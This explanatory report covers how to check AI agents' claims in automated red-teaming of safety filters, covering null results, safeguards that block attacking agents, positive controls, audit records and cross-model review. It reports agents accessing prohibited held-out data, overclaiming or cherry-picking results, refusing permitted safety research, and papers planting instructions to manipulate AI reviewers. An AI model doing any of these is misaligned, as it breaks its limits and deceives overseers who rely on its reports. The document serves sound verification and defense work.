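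Above all, the limit applies only to attacks like those the agent tried. An agent that sends 15,000 variations on three ideas learns a lot about those ideas but nothing about a fourth. Gray Swan's test of Fable 5.1 has a less obvious version of this problem. None of the 369 attacks that the model answered itself succeeded, which would put the success rate below 0.8%. But the classifier had probably sent the most suspicious requests to the older model, so the 0.8% does not show how Fable 5.1 would handle those.

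Some null results do not fit the formula. The test in *Constitutional Classifiers++* ran for more than 1,700 hours, but an hour of work is not an independent try with a fixed chance of success. The hours measure the testers' effort without giving a limit on the success rate.

### When the attacking model refuses

Attack research resembles the misuse that a model's safeguards are supposed to stop, so they may block an attacking agent before it gets started. Anthropic tested this by turning on the safeguards of the Claude model that carries out the attacks in Anvil. According to 智东西, the safeguards blocked up to 97% of the sessions. Apparently 85% of the blocked sessions, or about 82% of all sessions, ended at the first request.

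A null result can be almost worthless when safeguards block most of the agent's sessions. Suppose a report describes 1,000 independent sessions, none successful. If they all reached the target, the rule of three puts the success rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. If safeguards blocked 97% of them, only 30 sessions tested the defense, and the limit rises to about 10%. Even that limit is too low if the sessions that reached the target were the ones with the mildest attacks.

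Model providers' safeguards can also make a strong model look incapable by blocking its attempts. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) had agents search for flaws in the rules that software applies, rather than in AI defenses. In a test with an expanded budget, 8 of 160 attempts succeeded and safeguards blocked 21. Leaving out the blocked attempts raises the overall success rate only from 5% to 5.8%. But the 21 included every attempt by GPT-6 Astra, so its score of zero doesn't measure how well it can find such flaws.

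Readers can allow for refusals if a study counts them separately. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) does this for Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag security puzzles. It counts refused runs as failures and reports the refusal rate alongside the results, so readers can also calculate the success rate among the runs the agent did not refuse, which is a closer measure of its skill.

However, the number of refusals depends on how the software running the agent handles them. The Cybench agent stops at the first message that looks like a refusal. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), the software instead reminded the agent once that it had permission for the test, and none of the 400 runs with four models ended in a refusal. Runs that are stopped and recorded as refusals may therefore need only one more message to continue.

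Software can also misclassify a technical fault as a refusal. An earlier draft of the same study reported that Claude refused 42% of the time, but the figure was withdrawn because those runs had failed when Anthropic's servers were short of capacity. An agent can make a similar mistake by blaming a safety rule when a tool has stopped working without any obvious sign. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) tested for this with 30 harmless office requests, deliberately replacing the tools' output with empty or incomplete responses that looked normal.

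Models do not refuse all safety research. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) asked five models to help with experiments on other AI systems, including some that might raise concerns about those systems' welfare. In the two settings the paper describes as most valuable to safety, four models never refused and the fifth, Kimi, refused less than 1% of the time. In another experiment, Claude refused 15–17% of the time when the user gave no purpose or said the work might inform research, and 51% of the time when the user said it was not for research.

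An agent's instructions can change how often it refuses, so a tester who doesn't state the purpose of an attack may be measuring the effect of leaving it out. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) tested models as research assistants inside an AI company, where they sometimes refused tasks. Its design is useful for separating these effects because it compared the same activities with safety-related and general research motivations, so a difference between the two would be due to the motivation.

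Researchers sometimes avoid refusals by narrowing the test. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol retrain a small model whose safety training had been removed. They left biological and medical questions out of the test sets to avoid triggering safeguards. They disclosed this exclusion, which is a sensible way to get an experiment to run. But if researchers excluded the same topics from a search for jailbreaks and found none, the result would not cover biological weapons, one of the misuses that worry developers most.

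### Testing the agent on defenses known to be breakable

Positive controls test most of the other explanations for a failure at once. An agent that has broken tools, refuses the task or gives up early will probably fail on the controls as well, and the tester knows that the defense was not the reason for those failures.

The simplest control is the target model with its defense switched off. If the agent cannot get harmful replies from a model that gives them readily, the fault is probably in the tools, the judge or the agent's willingness to attack. Passing this control shows almost nothing about skill, so testers also need defenses that take work to break. The agent should not know which targets are controls, because it might try harder on a target it knows is breakable.

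The share of the harder controls that the agent breaks estimates d in the formula above. Suppose again that 80% of defenses like the target are breakable. If the agent breaks 18 of 20 controls and then fails on the target, the chance that the target is breakable falls to about 29%. If it breaks only 6 of 20, the chance falls only to about 74%.

Few studies of safety defenses have included such controls by design, but Nasr and colleagues' comparison of people and automated search works in the same way. People broke every scenario, and the search broke 69% of them. If we start with the same 80% estimate that a scenario is breakable, a failure by that search would lower the estimate to 55%.

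An agent can break every one of a handful of controls and still miss many breakable defenses. If it breaks all n controls, the reasoning behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n) on the share of breakable defenses it misses. The table applies this bound to a target that had an 80% chance of being breakable before the agent failed on it.

| Controls broken | Highest plausible miss rate | Chance the target is breakable, at that miss rate |
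|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 45% | 64% |
| 20 of 20 | 14% | 36% |
| 60 of 60 | 5% | 16% |

The controls also have to be about as hard to break as the target. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of AutoAdvExBench's teaching exercises but only 13% of its real defenses. If a tester used the exercises as controls, a failure would seem to lower the chance that the target can be broken from 80% to 50%. With the real defenses as controls, the chance would fall only to about 78%.

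Good controls are hard to find. The agent may have seen attacks on well-known broken defenses during training. Testers can plant a weakness in a new defense instead, but planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Every control also has a weakness that somebody already knows about, while the target may have one that nobody has thought of. All three problems make the agent's miss rate look lower than it is.

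## Which checks make an agent's finding trustworthy?

An agent's finding is trustworthy when someone else can rerun it or trace it through the records of the work. Reading the finished report catches few errors, even when the reader is a strong AI model. The right checks depend on the claim. Replaying a saved attack can settle whether a defense breaks, but no single check can show that a defense is robust.

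### What auditors find with and without the records

DiscoveryAgent, a research system from Stanford University, saves every step of its work, including its code, data and intermediate reports. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues tested whether a second agent could use those records to catch false claims (*DiscoveryAgent*, 2026).

The researchers took 50 claims from the system's report on classifying variable stars and had a language model falsify 25 of them by inflating numbers, removing caveats or describing checks that never took place. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. The auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, then labeled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

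They graded the auditor with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged claims that were false) with recall (the share of false claims that it flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect auditor scores 1. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 with the records and 0.268 with only the report. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so GPT-5.6 Sol probably flagged very few without the records. If every claim it flagged was false, it caught about four of the 25 false claims.

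A larger share of the auditor's flags would be false alarms in an ordinary report, where fewer claims are false. If its precision and recall were both 96.5% in the test, it wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the true claims. In a report with two false claims among 50, it would typically flag both, plus one or two true ones. The auditor would still be useful, because a person can check three or four claims much faster than 50.

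The records also have to be well organized. The same auditor did worse on the records of two other research agents. One report had raised a data coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six audits caught the change, because the main summary pointed to another file for the correct number. All three audits of another report missed that it had dropped a warning about using the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. In attack research, readers would learn from that warning that the test cases were not really held out.

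A second experiment tested whether audit agents help people. Eight machine learning researchers each had an hour to find errors in an agent-written paper with 36 planted ones. Half had only the paper and the code and could not use AI tools. The others also had the full records and an audit agent they could question.

| Average per person | Paper and code | Also records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
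| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The second group found 14 times as many planted errors as the first, but that ratio is unreliable because the first group found only one error in total. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the records and how much from AI help. Even the second group found less than 10% of the planted errors on average, partly because Queen and colleagues had removed the easy ones beforehand. An hour with a good audit tool is therefore far from a complete check.

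The audit agent made mistakes too. In one session it reported a statistical inconsistency, then withdrew the claim when the researcher pointed to a figure that explained it.

But an audit agent also found a serious error that nobody had planted: DiscoveryAgent had downloaded held-out test data, which its instructions prohibited. The audit agent also identified when this had happened. Because the system had saved its state after every round, the researchers could go back to an earlier round, block the download and redo the later work. Without those saved states, they might have had to discard the whole project.

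The auditors in these experiments could read the records but not change them. For other work, the team used a version of the auditor that could rerun analyses but had to write its results to a separate folder, which kept the original evidence intact.

### Requiring evidence before accepting a claim

Software can also reject any claim submitted without evidence. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) tested this on eight small tasks, such as training an image model, with agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

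| Setup | Result on eight tasks |
|---|---|
| No required evidence | Agents claimed success on all eight, and none could be verified |
| Check after each run | Two claims failed the check |
| Checks before and after each run | Seven claims verified, one task blocked before it ran |

Before a run, EviBound makes the agent list the files and measurements that would prove success, and rejects placeholders. Afterward, it looks up the run in a tracking program, confirms that it finished, and checks that the listed files exist. It can also check that a measurement falls within an agreed range.

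The agents could have completed some tasks despite the result of zero out of eight, because saving evidence was optional in that setup. Chen counts all eight claims as hallucinations, but "unverifiable" would be more accurate.

The check after the run was the main safeguard against unsupported claims. It caught both failures in the second setup. In one, the agent recorded only five of the eight measurements it had promised, and in the other it failed to save its output. The earlier check mainly prevented wasted runs. The paper gives both five and six as the number of tasks that passed in the second setup. Each setup ran only once, with a model that is now old.

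Together, the two checks raised the total running time from 24 to 26 minutes, or about 8%. Since they add so little time, there is little reason to accept claims that aren't supported by an actual run, which were common among the agents in MLR-Bench.

However, EviBound checks only that evidence exists, so an attack experiment in which the filter never ran could pass. Someone still has to check that the experiment tested the right thing.

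### Reviews by other models

Having a different model review an agent's work may catch errors the agent missed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by fresh sessions of Claude caught 64 errors (42.7%), while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 85 (56.7%).

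The improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A single GPT-5.4 review caught 64 errors, the same number as two Claude reviews. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could be due to chance. A weaker model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

The scoring may also have favored GPT-5.4. A program matched each review to Korean descriptions of the errors, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English, so the program may have missed some of Claude's correct findings.

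Song found problems in the study's own data that any audit of agents' work should look for. The original scoring had treated 14 failed calls to a model as reviews that found no errors. In another run, 92% of the reviewer's comments appeared word for word in the script that created the result files, so Song could not confirm that a model had produced them. Song left both out of the final analysis.

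Pooling reviewers catches more errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The study did not measure false alarms, which would also add up across reviewers.

All seven errors that every reviewer missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Omissions matter most for claims of robustness, which can be wrong because of attacks the agent never tried or sessions it left out. A program can check for omissions by comparing the report with a list of required items, as EviBound does.

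Reviewers also benefit from tools. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a system that checks citations against their sources and recalculates numbers with code. It concludes that tools help when they do something the model cannot do alone. For attack research, a useful tool would recalculate the attack success rate from the record of every attempt.

A model's overall score for a paper is less useful than a list of specific errors. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that reviews written entirely by language models scored papers of every quality higher than human reviews did, and that the models' scores barely rose as the papers got better. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), language models scored machine-written papers above comparable human-written ones. For the 15 pairs where the models most favored the machine-written paper, human judges preferred the human-written one 56.7% of the time and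 the machine-written one 33.3%. People and models probably disagree less on typical pairs.

Other results are more favorable to model reviewers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones among 300 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Gemini's ratings were too high for some rejected papers, while the OpenAI and Claude models' ratings were closer to those of the human reviewers. So a model's score can help sort papers, but a high score is not evidence that a particular attack success rate is correct.

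Papers can also contain attacks on their reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), an account of a conference for AI-written papers, reports that two submissions tried to manipulate the AI reviewers. In attack research, an AI auditor could be manipulated by accident, because it has to read files full of jailbreaks and planted instructions. An ordinary program that counts successes doesn't follow instructions in the files it reads, so it should do as much of the checking as possible.

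### Which checks each claim needs

When an agent reports that it broke a defense, it should save the exact attack, the version of the defense, the model's settings and the number of tries it needed. Someone else should then replay the attack on a separately installed copy of the defense that the agent has never touched. A person or a second judge should read the reply to confirm that it does what the attacker wanted. The tester should also send the request without the attack as a baseline.

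One failed replay does not refute an agent's claim that an attack works. If an attack works on 20% of tries, ten replays will all fail about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). It takes 14 replays to bring that chance below 5%. The agent therefore needs to report how often the attack works so that the tester knows how many replays to run.

A claim that one attack is stronger than another needs scoring code the agent cannot edit, held-out cases, equal budgets and a log of every run. Both attacks should get the same number of tries, computing time and amount of feedback from the scorer. The older attack should also get a fair share of tuning, since tuning alone greatly improved the best existing method in Claudini.

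In the August 2026 study of ten alignment failures, Chen and colleagues built several of these checks into the agents' working environment. Every method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. Before training, the agent had to describe its method, and the software locked the description so the agent could not invent a new explanation after seeing the result. One monitor looked for forbidden shortcuts in the code, and another checked that the code matched the description. Any edit to the code needed new approval. A separate program then scored the trained model.

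Because these rules did not prevent lucky reruns, researchers also have to log every run and test the winning method again on fresh cases.

If the agent also says its attack is new, someone has to search the earlier literature. Ding and colleagues surveyed 24 research systems and found that only 38% reported any method for checking novelty.

**A claim that a defense is robust** needs everything a comparison needs, plus positive controls, several different attackers and a stated budget. The attackers should use different methods. For example, testers could combine an agent that writes its own attacks, an automated search, a collection of published attacks and human attackers. The budget should count only sessions that reached the defense.

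It is best to agree on the attackers, controls and budget before the work starts, so that the agent cannot stop early.

### Correcting an imagined report

Suppose an agent tests two filters and drafts this conclusion: "Our new attack beats Filter A on 60% of requests, compared with 12% for the best earlier attack. Filter B is robust, since none of our 600 sessions broke it."

The table follows the claim about Filter A through the checks. Each row keeps the corrections from the rows above it.

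| Check | Fault it catches | New attack | Earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the agent's draft) | | 60% | 12% |
| Trace each number to its run | The 12% came from a test of another filter | 60% | 30% |
| Replay the attacks on an untouched copy of the filter | The agent's copy crashed on long inputs and let them through | 48% | 30% |
| Have a person read the successes | The judge counted harmless replies | 40% | 25% |
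| Give both attacks the same budget | The new attack had ten tries per request and the earlier one had one | 40% | 36% |
| Run both once on 200 held-out requests | The agent had tuned its attack on the test requests and reported the best of eight runs | 31% | 35% |

A program like the claim checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built could do part of the first check. But the new attack would still have looked twice as strong as the earlier one. Replaying the attack would not have revealed the unequal budgets, and testing on held-out requests would not have revealed the crashing filter if the agent had used the same faulty copy.

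The new attack still produced confirmed harmful replies to 62 of the 200 held-out requests, which supports the claim that Filter A can be broken. The results don't support the claim that the new attack is stronger, because the earlier attack did slightly better in the final test, though the difference of four percentage points could be due to chance.

According to the log, safeguards on the attacking model blocked 450 of the 600 sessions on Filter B, so only 150 tested the filter. The tester then gives the agent ten comparable filters known to be breakable, and the agent breaks four. If Filter B had an 80% chance of being breakable beforehand, the agent's failure to break it lowers that chance only to about 71%.

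The tester then runs a second attacker with a different model and method. It breaks seven of the ten controls but fails against Filter B in 400 sessions. If the two attackers miss weaknesses independently, their failures together lower the chance that Filter B is breakable to about 42%. If the second attacker can break everything the first one can, the first attacker's failure adds no information and the chance is about 55%. These figures are rough because ten controls give only an approximate success rate.

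The corrected conclusion would read: "Filter A can be broken. With ten tries per request, our attack got harmful replies to 62 of 200 new requests, about as many as the best earlier attack. One attacker failed to break Filter B in 150 sessions, and another failed in 400. But on ten filters known to be breakable, the first attacker failed on six and the second on three, so Filter B may have weaknesses that both missed."

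### Who should do the checking?

The two estimates for Filter B differ only in how much the attackers' blind spots overlap. Overlap also matters when checking an agent's work, because an auditor that makes the same mistakes as the agent will approve them.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) examines what happens when similar models write software, defend it and test it for flaws. For AI safety defenses, one family of models could write a filter, serve as the filter and search for attacks on it. An attack that those models all miss could then get past all three stages.

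Ghanem argues that independence belongs to a pair, such as an agent and its auditor, and that researchers should measure it. The measure compares how often the auditor misses two kinds of errors:

ρ = miss rate on the agent's own errors / miss rate on errors from other sources.

If ρ is 1, the auditor is as good at catching the agent's errors as anyone else's. Suppose it misses 20% of errors that other people planted but 50% of the agent's own, so ρ is 2.5. If 10% of the agent's experiments contain a serious error, 5% of all its experiments will pass the audit with one. An estimate based only on the planted errors would have been 2%.

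A high value could mean that the agent and the auditor share blind spots, or only that the agent's errors are subtler than the planted ones. Researchers could test which explanation is right by giving both sets of errors to a different kind of auditor, such as a human expert. If the expert's ratio is just as high, the agent's errors are probably hard for everyone to catch.

Choosing a model from another company does not guarantee independence, since companies train their models on much of the same public text. Song's results are consistent with this. If Claude and GPT-5.4 had missed errors independently, one review by each would together have caught about 96 of the 150 errors, but they caught 85. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found a similar pattern in reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Scientists judged the AI reviewers competitive with the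 best human ones, but the AI reviewers' comments overlapped far more than the human reviewers' did.

Using different models still helps. Ghanem cites an experiment in which coding agents wrote 48 versions of the same program. Taking the majority answer of three versions reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, although many versions failed on the same inputs. Even an agent's own checks can help. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the main agent caught all five false results from its subagents. Ghanem's broader claim that similar models fail together across building, defending and testing is still a hypothesis.

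Checks run by ordinary programs are more independent because they do not rely on a model's judgment. In the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 ran both the agents and the monitor that approved their code, so the monitor may have had the same blind spots as the agents. But the operating system kept the held-out data away from the agents, and that protection did not depend on what the models noticed.

A program can count how many replies meet a definition of harm, but people have to choose the definition and the threat model. Ghanem adds that a person should be accountable for the testing and able to stop it.

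Human reviewers can lose their independence too. A person who sees an auditor's verdict first may simply agree with it, so Ghanem recommends that people record their own judgment beforehand. A reviewer who never disagrees with an auditor that sometimes makes mistakes is probably not checking, and organizations can test for this by planting known errors in the work.

### Errors that people are likely to miss

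Bowkis and colleagues argue that human review may work less well on agents' research than on people's. Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Agents may also make mistakes a reviewer wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. They can also produce so much research that reviewers have to rush.

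Combining many results creates another problem, because the results may not be independent. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that all support the safety of a model but rely on the same unproven assumption. A reader who treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be much too confident. Ten failed attacks by similar agents could mislead a reader in the same way.

This argument is about research on whether future AI systems have dangerous hidden goals, a question nobody can safely test directly. It applies only weakly to claims that an attack breaks a defense, because a tester can replay the attack.

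Rerunning an agent's experiments is not enough to verify its findings, especially a finding that a defense is robust. Bowkis and colleagues point out that automated attack testing involves many judgment calls, including which behaviors to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what the model did. A tester can rerun every experiment and still not notice that the agent looked for the wrong behavior.

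The argument is mostly theoretical, but Bowkis and colleagues propose a way to test it. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another would try to find them with AI help. The human study of DiscoveryAgent was a small version of this, with only one paper. Its low detection rate supports their concern, but it did not compare the errors agents make naturally with those people make.

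### Cost and secrecy

Checks by software and agents are much cheaper than checks by people. In the August study, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processors, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. It makes sense to run the automatic checks on every claim and have people review only what those checks cannot settle. A person may only have to read a few replies to check a claimed break, but a robustness claim takes much longer because someone has to consider which attacks are missing.

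Other researchers need a copy of an attack to rerun it, but publishing a working attack also gives it to people who would misuse it. Researchers can instead send the attack privately to the defense's developer and an independent tester, and publish the threat model, the scoring code and the results. They can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the attack file. If the file is released later, anyone can use the hash to check that it hasn't been changed.

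The drawback is that most readers then have to trust the tester. This is easier if the tester works for neither the defense's developer nor the agent's, and publishes failed replays as well as successful ones. Fixing the defense may make it safer to release the attack later, but the same attack could still work on other systems.

The test cases may have to stay secret too. Ghanem recommends that researchers protect and regularly replace the errors they use to test auditors, because an attacker who knows them can learn to get around the auditor. Held-out requests and positive controls also stop being useful once an agent has trained on them.

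The replay can also cause harm if it runs on a live system. Ghanem would let agents attack an isolated copy without approval for each step, as long as the copy has no network access and someone can stop the test. For a live system, a person would have to approve each target and set a time limit.
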